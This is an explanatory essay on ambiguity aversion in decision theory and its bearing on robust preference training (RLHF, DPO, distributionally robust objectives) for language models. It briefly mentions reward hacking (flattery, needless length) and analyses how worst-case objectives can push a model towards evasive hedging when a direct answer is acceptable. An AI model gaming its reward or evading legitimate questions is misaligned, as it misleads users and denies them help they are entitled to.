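# What ambiguity-averse training objectives imply for the values a language model acquires

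## What is ambiguity aversion, and how can a training objective have it?

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Economists and psychologists have studied it in people since around 1960, mostly by asking them to choose between bets. A developer who does not fully trust the data behind a language model can train the model to maximize its worst result across a set of plausible data distributions or rewards, whereas ordinary training relies on a single estimate. Such an objective ranks models much as an ambiguity-averse person ranks bets. It is far less clear whether the trained model becomes cautious, pessimistic, or merely evasive, and those words need definitions before anyone can test this.

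### Two urns

The standard illustration of ambiguity aversion is a thought experiment from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Urn II holds exactly 50 red and 50 black. You name a colour, draw a ball from one of the urns, and win $100 if the colours match. Most people are indifferent between red and black within either urn, but prefer to draw from Urn II whether they are betting on red or on black.

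No probability q of drawing red from Urn I fits those answers, because preferring Urn II for red implies that q is below one half, while preferring Urn II for black implies that q is above one half. Uncertainty with known odds, as in Urn II, is risk. Uncertainty about the odds themselves is ambiguity, which Ellsberg tied to the "amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity' of information". Unanimity matters for language models because, in his view, ambiguity can be high even with plenty of information if the sources conflict.

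Ambiguity-averse people will accept somewhat worse odds to avoid ambiguity. Many of Ellsberg's respondents stayed with Urn II when he cut its winning balls to 49, but people switch once the known odds get bad enough. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, review experiments that found the aversion in students, actuaries and executives. But they also report that it shrinks when experimenters ask for a separate price for each bet, and that some people prefer the ambiguous option when the known chance of a good outcome is small.

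Expected utility, the standard theory of choice, has no room for any of this. It values an option f by averaging the utility u of its outcomes over the possible states of the world s:

value of f = Σ q(s) · u(f(s))

A person who follows this formula behaves as if certain that q is the right distribution, as Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, puts it. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) replaced the single q with a set C of distributions and took the lowest expected utility over the set:

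value of f = minimum over p in C of Σ p(s) · u(f(s))

This is the maxmin rule. Let $100 have utility 1 and nothing have utility 0, and suppose C allows Urn I to be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent red. A bet on red from Urn I is then worth 0.4, because its worst case is 40 per cent red. A bet on black is also worth 0.4, because its worst case is 60 per cent red. Either bet on Urn II is worth 0.5. The rule reproduces Ellsberg's pattern because the worst case changes with the bet. Tossing a coin to choose the colour raises the value of a bet on Urn I to 0.5, since it gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn holds. A weak preference for such mixtures is one of the axioms from which Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule.

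The worst case need not be extreme. If C includes every possible composition of Urn I, the bet is worth 0, but a smaller set can give it a higher value. Ellsberg proposed a weighted average of the best-guess expectation and the worst reasonable one, with more weight on the best guess the more confident the person is. With a weight of 0.8 on an even split and 0.2 on the worst conceivable urn, the bet is again worth 0.4. The two calculations agree because Ellsberg's rule is a special case of maxmin.

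So a great deal hangs on the size of the set. A common way to build one starts from a nominal distribution Q, the best guess, and admits every distribution P close enough to it in Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(s) · ln(P(s)/Q(s))

If Q is the fair urn and P is an urn with 60 per cent red, the divergence is 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.020 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If P has 90 per cent red, the divergence is about 0.37. Swapping P and Q in that last case gives 0.51, so their order matters. A KL ball contains all distributions within a radius η of the nominal one, and a radius just over 0.02 gives the range of 40 to 60 per cent used above. Constraint preferences rank options by their worst expected utility over a KL ball, and Strzalecki classes them as a special case of maxmin. The closely related multiplier preferences penalise divergence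 with a weight θ instead of setting a fixed limit.

### How preference training works

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer y to a prompt x, and researchers call this rule a policy. Preference training adjusts the policy to favour answers people like. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) still describes as the dominant way to align large models with what users want. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) lays out the steps of RLHF.

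The developer begins with a model already fine-tuned on good examples. This is the reference policy, written π₀ here. For each prompt the developer samples two answers from it, and a person marks the better one. To turn these choices into numbers, the developer assumes that every answer has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer a to answer b follows the Bradley-Terry formula:

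P(a beats b) = exp(r(x,a)) / [exp(r(x,a)) + exp(r(x,b))] = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Two answers with equal rewards each have a predicted 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and a one-point gap gives the higher-reward answer a 73 per cent chance. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them. Comparisons therefore cannot measure absolute quality.

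Next comes the reward model, usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score. The developer fits it by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)) over the collected pairs, where a is the answer the person preferred. Then the developer trains the policy π itself to maximize

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The coefficient β sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy near its starting point. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was fitted to, so a policy that strays too far can get high scores without improving, a failure known as reward hacking. Hahami and colleagues list flattery of the user and needless length among its symptoms. Without the penalty, the policy may also collapse onto a few high-scoring replies. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the same objective as central to several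 alignment techniques.

The objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards 1 and 0. The better answer's probability is 73 per cent with β = 1 and 88 per cent with β = 0.5, and with β = 0.1 the better answer is almost certain. For real text, computing Z(x) means summing over every possible answer, which takes too much computation, so developers approximate the solution with reinforcement learning.

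Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced, avoids that sum. Solve the equation above for the reward and you get β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term, β · log Z(x), that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, so the shared term cancels. What remains is a loss that the developer can minimize directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model:

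−log σ( β · log[π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)] − β · log[π(b|x)/π₀(b|x)] )

Training on this loss raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, and makes the largest updates on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

### Where the worst case comes in

Both the reward-model loss and the DPO loss are averages over whatever comparisons the developer collected. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces this average with a worst case. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) defines the decision maker's problem as minimizing the largest expected loss over an ambiguity set, a family of distributions consistent with what is known. If utility is the negative of loss, this is the maxmin rule, which the paper cites as a theoretical basis for the field. The worst case in DRO is a distribution, and the loss is still averaged under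 it. A related method, robust optimization, guards against the single worst outcome, which can make it far too conservative. When the ambiguity set in DRO is a ball around a reference distribution, shrinking the radius to zero gives ordinary training.

The contents of the set depend on what the trainer distrusts, which may be the preference data. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) worry that a model tuned on one population's comparisons will serve users from another region or with newer tastes. They treat each prompt, with its two answers and the person's choice, as one draw from a nominal distribution. One of their methods minimizes the worst-case expected DPO loss over a KL ball around that distribution.

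The trainer may instead distrust the reward. Hahami and colleagues give each answer a distribution of possible rewards instead of the usual single score. In their example, eight of ten reward models rate a suspect answer highly and two flag it. An imagined adversary shifts weight towards the low scores, subject to a penalty for doing so, and the answer loses more reward the more the models disagree. This doubt about the reward could remain even if the comparisons were a perfect sample of future users' choices, because training can lead the policy to answers unlike any that people compared.

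The population of users is a third possible source of ambiguity, though the word "ambiguity" fits less well here. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, divide the comparisons by group, for example by demographic, and train for the group with the highest loss. Formally, this is also a worst case over data, because the ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups' datasets. But the trainer may know exactly what each group prefers and be unsure only how much weight each should get, or may be unwilling to let the majority decide. The rule is therefore at least as much about fairness as about unknown probabilities. Ramesh and colleagues concede that it may be too conservative and may lower average performance.

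In all of these methods, the worst case is part of the trainer's objective, which determines the model that training favours. This does not settle whether the model itself becomes averse to ambiguity, which can be determined only from its behaviour.

### Cautious, pessimistic, evasive

A cautious model gives up expected quality to avoid a bad or uncertain outcome. An experimenter can measure how much it gives up by offering it options with stated odds. Repeating the test with vague odds would show how much of the loss is due to ambiguity in particular, much as Ellsberg did by lowering the share of winning balls in Urn II.

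A pessimistic model states or acts on probabilities of bad outcomes that are higher than the evidence supports. Researchers can test for this by checking whether its probabilities for many such outcomes are, on average, higher than the known frequencies. An evasive model refuses, hedges or answers generically when a direct answer was wanted and acceptable. Researchers can measure evasion as the share of questions that get no direct answer, using only questions that people have already judged fit for one, because declining a dangerous request is not evasion.

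The literature does not consistently distinguish pessimism from caution. Strzalecki describes a decision maker whose pessimism leads to caution. Hahami and colleagues, like many in machine learning, use "pessimism" to mean lowering a reward where it is uncertain, which is closer to caution as defined here. Ellsberg distinguished the two more carefully, describing his typical respondent as conservative, someone who "does not actually expect the worst" but chooses as though it were somewhat more likely than the best estimate implies.

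A model can be cautious, pessimistic or evasive without having the other two traits. In a made-up example, a user asks which of two repairs to make to a failing database. The quick repair is worth 10 points if it works and nothing if it fails. Past records put its failure rate at 10 per cent, so it is worth 9 points on average. The slow repair is worth 7 points for certain. A model that reports the risk as 10 per cent and recommends the slow repair is only cautious. It gives up 2 points on average for safety, but its odds are accurate and its answer is direct. A model that puts the risk at 20 per cent and still recommends the quick repair is only pessimistic, because by its own estimate the quick repair is worth 8 points on average. A model is evasive but neither cautious nor pessimistic if it estimates the risk at 10 per cent and would choose the quick repair when running the database itself,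 yet tells the user only that both options have merits and a professional should decide.

The recommendation alone can mislead, though, because a pessimistic model that believed the risk was 40 per cent would also value the quick repair at 6 and recommend the slow one. Asking both models for the probability tells them apart if they report it faithfully. Another check is to reverse the stakes by offering both a bet that pays off if the quick repair fails, at odds that would be fair for a 25 per cent risk. The pessimistic model should accept the bet, and the cautious one should turn it down.

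## How do multiplier preferences differ from a KL ball?

The KL ball around the fair urn has a sharp cutoff, so an urn with 60 per cent red counts in full but one with 62 per cent doesn't count at all. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who study how people should decide when they distrust their own statistical models, use both the ball and a softer criterion with no cutoff.

Write q for the nominal distribution, p for any alternative, and u(s) for the utility of an option in state s. Constraint preferences, the ball, value the option at

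minimum over p with KL(p ‖ q) ≤ η of Σ p(s) · u(s)

Multiplier preferences value it at

minimum over all p of [ Σ p(s) · u(s) + θ · KL(p ‖ q) ]

In both formulas an imagined adversary picks the probabilities that make the option look worst. Under the KL ball, the adversary can move at most η nats from the reference distribution. Under the multiplier criterion, it can move any distance but incurs a penalty of θ per nat. A low θ puts only a small penalty on distortion and so expresses a lot of doubt, while an infinite θ gives ordinary expected utility. The radius η measures only distance between distributions, but θ is measured in utility per nat, and several of the differences below come from those units.

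### Deriving the worst case

To solve the multiplier problem, differentiate the bracket with respect to each p(s), with an extra constant μ to keep the probabilities summing to one:

u(s) + θ · ln(p(s)/q(s)) + θ + μ = 0

The last two terms are the same in every state, so they only rescale the answer:

p*(s) = q(s) · exp(−u(s)/θ) / Z, where Z = Σ q(s) · exp(−u(s)/θ)

The bracket is convex in p, so this is the minimum. This step, called exponential tilting, moves probability towards the outcomes the decision maker least wants. QuantEcon's online lecture *Risk and Model Uncertainty* compares it to a statistical Murphy's law. The RLHF solution has the same form with the sign of the exponent reversed.

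The value follows by substitution. Taking logs of the solution gives θ · ln(p*(s)/q(s)) = −u(s) − θ · ln Z. Put that into the bracket and u(s) cancels in every state, leaving

value = −θ · log E[exp(−u/θ)]

with the expectation taken under q. Nobody has to search over distributions to compute it. For large θ the value is close to the mean of u minus its variance divided by 2θ, and QuantEcon shows that this is exact when utility has a normal distribution. As θ shrinks towards zero, the value falls to the worst outcome that q allows. It can't fall further, because the KL divergence is infinite for any p that gives weight to something q rules out. Neither criterion protects anyone against an outcome missing from the nominal distribution.

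### A hedged answer against a direct one

Suppose a model can give a hedged answer worth 1 for certain, or a direct answer worth 2 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2. The direct answer has a mean of 1.4, so an expected-utility maximiser would choose it. The table gives the direct answer's value as doubt increases.

| θ | Adversary's chance of the bad outcome | KL (nats) | Expected utility at that chance | Multiplier value |
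|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.20 | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.036 | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.109 | 0.79 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.93 | −0.50 | 0.43 |

The last column is the fourth plus θ times the third. The direct answer does better than the hedge at θ = 5 but much worse at θ = 1. The ranking switches at about θ = 2.24.

The adversary's tilt depends on the option, so the second column does not show what the decision maker believes, and multiplier preferences are not pessimistic in the sense defined earlier. The hedge pays the same in both states, so the adversary gains nothing by distorting the odds and leaves the chance of the bad outcome at 0.20. If the option is instead a prize worth 3 that pays out only when the direct answer would have gone wrong, the adversary lowers the chance of that same event to 0.12 at θ = 5. The event therefore has a different worst-case probability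 for each of the three options: the direct answer, the hedge and the prize. QuantEcon describes this as pessimism used instrumentally, to protect against a wrong model.

### θ as the price of a bigger ball

The ball leads to tilted distributions too. Minimizing expected utility subject to KL(p ‖ q) ≤ η amounts to minimizing

Σ p(s) · u(s) + θ · [KL(p ‖ q) − η]

where θ is now a Lagrange multiplier, a price set just high enough that the adversary spends exactly its budget. The term −θη does not depend on p, so the derivative is the same as before and so is the solution. All that remains is to find the θ at which the tilted distribution has a KL divergence of exactly η. For the direct answer, a radius of 0.036 goes with θ = 5 and a radius of 0.93 with θ = 1. The multiplier is also the rate at which worst-case expected utility falls as the ball grows. Starting from a radius of 0.036, an extra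 0.01 nats costs about 0.05 of utility.

Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, extend this from a single option to a whole decision problem. They show that for any ball of positive radius, some θ makes the multiplier criterion choose the same action against the same worst case. This is why Christensen (2019), in *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers*, can call the two criteria observationally equivalent while noting that they order plans differently. An observer who sees only the chosen action can't tell which criterion produced it, but may be able to if they also see how the decision maker ranks the rejected options.

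In the row for θ = 3, the two criteria rank the answers differently. The adversary's distribution for the direct answer is the same under both, with a 0.40 chance of the bad outcome. Under a ball of radius 0.109, the direct answer is worth 0.79 and the hedge ranks higher. The multiplier criterion adds the 0.33 penalty for the adversary's distortion, which brings the direct answer to 1.11 and ranks it above the hedge. The 2004 result requires that some θ favor the hedge, and any θ below 2.24 does, but θ = 3, the value that matches the ball on the direct answer, does not.

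Going the other way, from a given θ to a ball, also requires that it not matter whether the decision maker or the adversary moves first. With only two options the order does matter, since at θ = 3 the decision maker can secure 1.11 by moving first and 1.15 by moving second. Randomizing between the options closes this gap, provided the adversary sets the probabilities of the outcomes before the option is drawn. The best policy at θ = 3 then answers directly 69 per cent of the time and is worth 1.15. The adversary sets the probability of the bad outcome to one third, where both answers have the same expected utility, and the policy is also among the best for a ball of the matching radius, 0.049. A language model samples its answers, so the randomizing case is more relevant.

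The ball's hard edge also matters when the policy can randomize between answering directly and hedging. Under any ball wider than 0.049, the adversary can push the chance of the bad outcome above one third. Any probability of answering directly then lowers the worst-case payoff, so the best policy always hedges. Under the multiplier criterion, a small probability w of answering directly adds 0.4w to the mean payoff and incurs a penalty of only about 0.72w²/θ. The gain exceeds the penalty for small enough w, so the best policy sometimes answers directly at every positive θ. At θ = 1, it does so 23 per cent of the time. QuantEcon draws the same contrast with indifference curves, which have a kink under the ball where an option pays the same in every state, but are smooth there under multiplier preferences. In this simple setting, then, training with a ball can make a policy always hedge, while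 a multiplier objective only makes it hedge more often.

### What happens when the stakes rise

If every payoff in the example is ten times larger, the hedge is worth 10 and the direct answer 20 or −10, with the same nominal odds. A ball of radius 0.036 still puts the chance of the bad outcome at 0.31, so the direct answer is worth 10.6 and ranks above the hedge. With θ still at 5, the penalty for distortion is now small relative to the damage the adversary can do. The adversary raises the chance of the bad outcome to 0.99, and the direct answer's value under the multiplier criterion drops to about −2, below the hedge. Raising the stakes therefore makes the multiplier criterion more cautious but doesn't change the ball's ranking.

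This is why Hansen and Sargent prefer the ball on principle. *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences* (2016), a set of slides that carry their initials, LPH and TJS, describes the ball as the problem they are really interested in. Its radius is tied to how easily a statistician could tell two models apart, which gives a way to choose a plausible value, but a fixed θ can imply very different amounts of doubt in different contexts. They treat the multiplier problem as a computational step. They fix θ, solve the problem, compute the KL divergence of the resulting worst case, and try another θ until that divergence equals the radius they wanted.

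The argument is persuasive if doubt should depend only on the evidence, not on how much money is at stake. It is less persuasive to someone who wants extra care when a mistake would be expensive. Either way, θ has meaning only relative to the utility scale. If a developer doubles all the scores from a reward model and leaves θ unchanged, the amount of doubt in the objective doubles.

### The sure-thing principle and Strzalecki's theorem

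Both criteria belong to a larger family, the variational preferences, which Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini characterized in 2006:

value = minimum over p of [ Σ p(s) · u(s) + c(p) ]

The cost function c is convex and has a minimum of zero. If c(p) is zero inside a KL ball and infinite outside it, the formula gives constraint preferences. If c(p) is θ · KL(p ‖ q), the formula gives multiplier preferences. For a given utility function, a lower cost function means more aversion to uncertainty.

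Economists distinguish the members of the family by the patterns of choice they produce, because only choices can be observed. The pattern for the maxmin rule, which includes the KL ball as one case, is certainty independence. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) states it for statistical procedures as the requirement that a preference between two procedures stay the same when each is replaced, with equal probability, by the same constant-loss procedure. Multiplier preferences violate this requirement in the tenfold example. If each of the two high-stakes answers is replaced, with a known probability of 90 per cent, by an outcome worth 0, the stakes return to their original size, and at θ = 5 the preference changes from the hedge to the direct answer.

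Multiplier preferences follow the sure-thing principle, which Leonard Savage made one of the foundations of expected utility. If two options have the same outcome whenever some event happens, that shared outcome should not affect the choice between them.

A KL ball can violate this. Take three states, equally likely under q, and a ball of radius 0.044. Option f pays 1 in state A and 0 in state B, while option g pays 0.39 in both. In state C they pay the same amount. If that amount is 0, the worst case for f is a low chance of A and the worst case for g is a high chance of C, giving values of 0.200 for f and 0.204 for g. If the amount is 1, the worst case for f is a high chance of B and the worst case for g is a low chance of C. The values are then 0.52 for f and 0.51 for g, so f ranks higher. Changing the shared payment reverses the ranking because it changes which distribution in the ball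 is worst for each option.

Multiplier preferences cannot produce that reversal. Ranking options by −θ · log E[exp(−u/θ)] is equivalent to ranking them by Σ q(s) · [−exp(−u(s)/θ)], and the terms for state C cancel in any comparison. Strzalecki proved the converse in 2011. Suppose there are at least three separate events that the decision maker takes seriously, and a technical continuity condition holds. Then the variational preferences that satisfy the sure-thing principle are exactly the multiplier preferences, including ordinary expected utility as the limiting case of infinite θ.

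The theorem is surprising because the sure-thing principle does not involve KL divergence. The proof combines the principle with a property of variational preferences. Under these preferences, adding a constant k to an option's utility in every state raises its value by k, so adding k to every option never changes a ranking. The sure-thing principle requires the ranking to follow Σ q(s) · φ(u(s)) for some increasing function φ. For both to hold, φ(x + k) must be a rescaled and shifted copy of φ(x) for every k. Only straight lines and exponentials satisfy this, and aversion to uncertainty leaves the straight line and −exp(−x/θ). The closed form derived above turns the exponential back into a KL penalty, so no other divergence satisfies both conditions.

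For a developer, the states might be prompts. Suppose the policy is flexible enough to treat each prompt separately. Under a multiplier objective, the best answer to a medical question does not depend on how well the model handles tax questions. Under a KL ball it can depend on that, because the adversary has a single divergence limit for all the prompts and shifts weight toward the ones the model handles worst.

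### Doubt that looks like risk aversion

Multiplier preferences rank options by expected utility under the single distribution q, with −exp(−u/θ) in place of u. They therefore obey the sure-thing principle, but they are also hard to distinguish from ordinary risk aversion, which economists represent with a concave utility function, because −exp(−u/θ) is more concave than u.

Strzalecki gives an example in his lecture slides. One person has utility z for z dollars and a θ of 1. Another has utility −exp(−z) and trusts q completely. The two make the same choices when the odds of every option are a matter of judgement, with no dice or urns of known composition. Conversely, an expected-utility maximizer whose utility has an upper bound can be described as doubting q, with any value of θ. Control engineers had noticed the connection decades earlier and knew the exponential criterion as risk-sensitive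 control.

In the answering example, a doubter with θ = 1 and a risk-averse person who trusts the 20 per cent both choose the hedge, but an objective lottery distinguishes them. Suppose a machine pays 2 with a known 80 per cent chance and −1 with a known 20 per cent chance. Because the odds are known, the doubter values the machine at 1.4 and chooses it over a certain 1. The risk-averse person treats the machine like the direct answer and takes the certain 1 again.

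Ellsberg's urns serve the same purpose. If winning has utility 1 and losing 0, a multiplier decision maker with θ = 1.22 values a bet on either colour from Urn I at 0.40 and a bet on Urn II at 0.50. Strzalecki shows how to measure θ from this difference. The sure amount a person would accept in place of the Urn II bet reveals the curvature of their utility. They would accept less in place of the Urn I bet, and the size of the shortfall reveals θ.

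The equivalence limits what a multiplier objective can teach a model. Andrews and colleagues note that the multiplier criterion ranks statistical procedures exactly as someone would who trusted the statistical model completely but averaged exp(loss/θ) instead of the loss. A developer may intend this average to express distrust of the data, but it is equally a heavier penalty on large losses, and the trained model receives the same signal either way. Unless the objective itself separates known odds from doubtful ones, it gives the model no particular reason to treat them differently. If the model still disliked vague odds more than stated ones, the cause would have to be something else, such as its earlier training or the way it generalizes. The KL ball does not reduce to expected utility in this way, since no expected-utility maximizer could make the three-state choices above. But in a single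 problem where the observer sees only the chosen action, some θ would usually explain that action too.

### Doubting several models at once

So far the decision maker has had one nominal distribution. People often have several, perhaps from rival theories or conflicting datasets, and suspect that all of them are wrong. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, separate the two worries. They call the distributions that someone has a substantive reason to propose structured models, and the remaining distributions unstructured. The unstructured ones have no theory behind them and serve only as a "protective belt" around the others. With a set C of structured models, the KL version of their criterion is

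value = minimum over q in C of −θ · log E_q[exp(−u/θ)]

This is the lowest multiplier value across the structured models in C. It reduces to multiplier preferences when C has one member, and to the maxmin rule over C when θ is infinite.

The two worries together can change a decision that neither would change alone. Suppose the direct answer is wrong 20 per cent of the time in one set of records and 30 per cent in another. A decision maker who is unsure which set to believe, but certain that one is right, uses the lower expected value, 1.1, and answers directly. With only the first set and θ = 5, the direct answer has a value of 1.24 and is still chosen. With both sets and θ = 5, its value falls to 0.90, and the decision maker hedges.

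That last choice goes against both sets of records, since the direct answer has a higher expected utility than the hedge under each. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call a decision maker neutral towards misspecification if the decision maker always follows their structured models when the models agree. They prove that, within the class of decision rules they study, only the maxmin rule over C has this property. The KL version still follows the models on simple bets. If event A is at least as likely as event B under every model, it will not prefer a bet on B to the same bet on A.

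One of their axioms, caution, bears directly on hedging. They give the decision maker two rankings. The first is incomplete because it counts an option as better only if it is better under every structured model, allowing for error in each. The second governs actual choices and ranks every pair of options. Under the caution axiom, the decision maker chooses the sure thing unless the uncertain option is at least as good by the first ranking. In the example, the uncertain option fails this test under the model based on the second set of records, so the decision maker hedges. Whether that default is sensible depends on whether the hedge really is a sure thing, since a vague reply to someone who needs to act may also have uncertain consequences.

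Andrews and colleagues start from the opposite complaint, that a pure KL penalty can spend its doubt on things the decision maker knows. Their constrained multiplier preferences keep the penalty but limit the adversary to a set of distributions consistent with that knowledge:

value = minimum over p in C of [ Σ p(s) · u(s) + θ · KL(p ‖ q) ]

Here C is the set of distributions the decision maker has not ruled out. Suppose an audit has established that the direct answer goes wrong at most 25 per cent of the time. At θ = 1 the adversary would otherwise choose a probability of 0.83, but now it can go no higher than 0.25. The direct answer is then worth 1.26 instead of 0.43 and beats the hedge. An axiom called Indirect Pareto relates this criterion to constraint and multiplier preferences. The decision maker prefers an uncertain loss to a constant one exactly when both losses can be split into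 two parts so that a constraint preference favours the uncertain side in one part and a multiplier preference favours it in the other. If the decision maker knows certain averages, the problem also remains tractable, with a solution close to the closed form above and one extra number to solve for per average.

Their main application is estimating a parameter from a large sample under squared-error loss. The best estimator under the pure multiplier criterion is ordinary maximum likelihood, which a researcher with no doubts would also use. This is still true if the researcher adds a constraint on the mean of the sample averages. The best estimator differs from maximum likelihood only when the researcher also constrains higher moments of those averages, such as their variances.

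## Do robust decision makers in economics always act more cautiously?

In the examples so far, doubt has pushed the decision maker towards a hedge with a certain payoff, but few real decisions include one. A central bank that leaves interest rates alone is still exposed to changes in the economy. Robust decision makers are cautious in the sense defined earlier, because whenever doubt changes their choice, they give up some expected payoff under the nominal distribution to improve their worst case. But this caution can lead them to do either less or more than they would without doubt, and economists have found plenty of examples of both.

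### Staying out of markets and saving more

Suppose an investor who cares only about expected returns is considering an unfamiliar asset. Its average return, minus that of a safe asset, is somewhere between −1 and 3 per cent. An investor who assumed the midpoint would buy it. Under the maxmin rule, buying is worth −1 per cent and betting against the asset is worth −3 per cent, so the investor does neither. Ilut and Schneider (2022), in *Modeling Uncertainty as Ambiguity*, use this mechanism to explain why many people own no unfamiliar kinds of asset. Ordinary risk aversion explains this less easily. As the stake gets smaller, the cost of the risk shrinks faster than the expected gain, so a risk-averse investor buys at least a little of any asset with a higher expected return than the safe one. An investor with multiplier preferences does the same, just as the multiplier objective always left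 some chance of a direct answer.

Doubt about the income model also makes people save. In the textbook account, people save extra against an uncertain income only if their marginal utility is convex, meaning that an additional unit of consumption gains value at an increasing rate as consumption falls. Quadratic utility lacks this property, so a consumer with quadratic utility who trusts the income model saves the same amount however volatile income is. *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* (Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini, 1999) studies a consumer with quadratic utility who distrusts the model. The following example borrows from a numerical version in QuantEcon's *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings*.

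The consumer gets utility −½(20 − c)² from spending c, so she would be content with 20 a period. She discounts utility by a factor of 0.95 per period and earns interest at a rate that exactly offsets this, about 5.3 per cent. Spending 20 for ever would take wealth of 400, but her savings and expected future income are worth only 300. Call the difference the gap, G, and call 20 − c the shortfall, m. Next period's gap is

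(G − m)/0.95 + a shock

Most of the shock's variance of 9.09 comes from permanent changes in income, which have a standard deviation of only 0.15 but affect every later period.

If she trusts the model, she spends 15. The remaining 285 grows back to 300 on average, so she expects to spend 15 forever.

Now let her doubt the model, with θ = 50. The adversary can shift the average of the shock by v standard deviations, which has a KL divergence of v²/2. Suppose that a gap of G costs her ½pG² in present and future utility, plus a constant, for some number p still to be found. Choosing the most damaging shift has the same effect on her decision as replacing p, in next period's cost, with the larger number p/(1 − 9.09p/θ). She then picks the shortfall that minimizes ½m² plus the discounted cost of next period's gap. The answer is m = pG, and requiring p to be the same in every period gives

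p = 0.05 / (1 − 0.95 · 9.09/θ)

With infinite θ, p is 0.05 and the shortfall is 5. With θ = 50, p is 0.060, the shortfall is 6.04 and she spends 13.96. The 286.04 she keeps would grow to 301.1 under the nominal model, but the adversary takes 1.1 off that. She saves just enough to keep her wealth at 300 on average in the worst case. If the worst case doesn't happen, her wealth and spending drift upwards. (Below a θ of about 9.1 the problem has no solution, because the adversary's penalty no longer limits the damage.)

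The adversary's shift is always 1.1 per cent of the gap. A bad shock widens the gap and makes the next shift larger, so bad shocks that are unrelated in the nominal model tend to follow one another in the worst case.

### A doubtful saver or a patient one?

A more patient consumer would also save more. In this example, a consumer who trusts the model completely but has a discount factor of 0.961 also spends 13.96. She makes the same choice as the doubter in every later period, whatever happens to income, because the number p determines the whole spending plan and either doubt or patience can raise p.

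The theorem in Hansen and colleagues covers richer models, with habits and durable goods. It also allows the reverse comparison, which starts from the trusting consumer with a discount factor δ of 0.95 and looks for a doubter who copies her. That doubter must be less patient, with a discount factor of

δ − δ · α² / ((1 − δ) · θ)

where α² is the variance of changes in the trusting consumer's spending, here 0.0227. At θ = 50 this comes to 0.941. The doubter's impatience exactly cancels her extra saving, and she spends 15. So economists may describe robustness as equivalent to a higher discount factor or to a lower one, depending on which consumer they hold fixed, though its effect on saving is the same in both comparisons.

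Spending and saving data therefore can't be used to measure doubt. When the three economists fitted their model to US data for 1970 to 1996, they estimated a discount factor of 0.997 per quarter, but a slightly lower factor with the right amount of doubt would have fitted those data equally well. QuantEcon's *A Robust LQ Bewley Model* describes an economy of consumers who disagree about the process behind their income but behave identically.

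QuantEcon's lecture *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, named after the 1999 paper, explains that asset prices can distinguish doubt from patience. A consumer who doubts her model gives extra weight to falls in income, so she will pay more for an asset that pays out when income falls than a patient consumer who trusts her model. Separating the two explanations requires observing a different kind of choice, rather than more choices of the same kind.

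### Central banks that react less, and central banks that react more

The economist William Brainard made the classic case for doing less under uncertainty in a 1967 paper, which *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (Barlevy, 2010) compares with its robust counterpart. Suppose inflation will miss its target by x unless the central bank acts. A policy move of size r reduces the miss by a · r, and the bank wants to minimize the expected square of the remaining miss, (x − a · r)². If the bank knows that a is 1, it sets r = x and hits the target.

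Brainard's bank doesn't know a, but it does know the odds. Say a is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. Responding in full then leaves a loss of 0.25x² either way. Responding with 0.8x leaves 0.36x² if policy turns out weak and 0.04x² if it turns out strong, an average of 0.20x². The best response in general is

r = x · (mean of a) / ((mean of a)² + variance of a)

A central bank that is unsure how strongly its policy affects inflation does less, because a bigger move makes the outcome more variable. Economists call this attenuation. Uncertainty about other influences on inflation has no such effect, since the bank faces it whether it acts or not.

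If a is between 0.5 and 1.5, a bank that doesn't know the odds and minimizes its largest possible loss responds in full, which is more than the bank that knows the odds does. The full response has a worst-case loss of 0.25x², compared with 0.36x² for the other bank's response. As long as a is certainly positive, the robust response is x divided by the midpoint of the range. The response is 0.67x for a range from 0.5 to 2.5, where policy may be very powerful, and 1.43x for a range from 0.2 to 1.2, where it may be very weak.

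If a might be negative, the bank's move could make matters worse, so the robust bank does nothing. The switch is abrupt. When a ranges from 0.01 to 1.99, the bank responds in full, with a worst-case loss of 0.98x². When the range widens slightly, to between −0.01 and 2.01, a full response could lose 1.02x², so the bank does nothing and accepts a loss of x². Yet if a is 1, a full response would have removed the miss entirely. Barlevy, who defends robustness against several other criticisms, concedes that this has a "tail-wagging-the-dog aspect".

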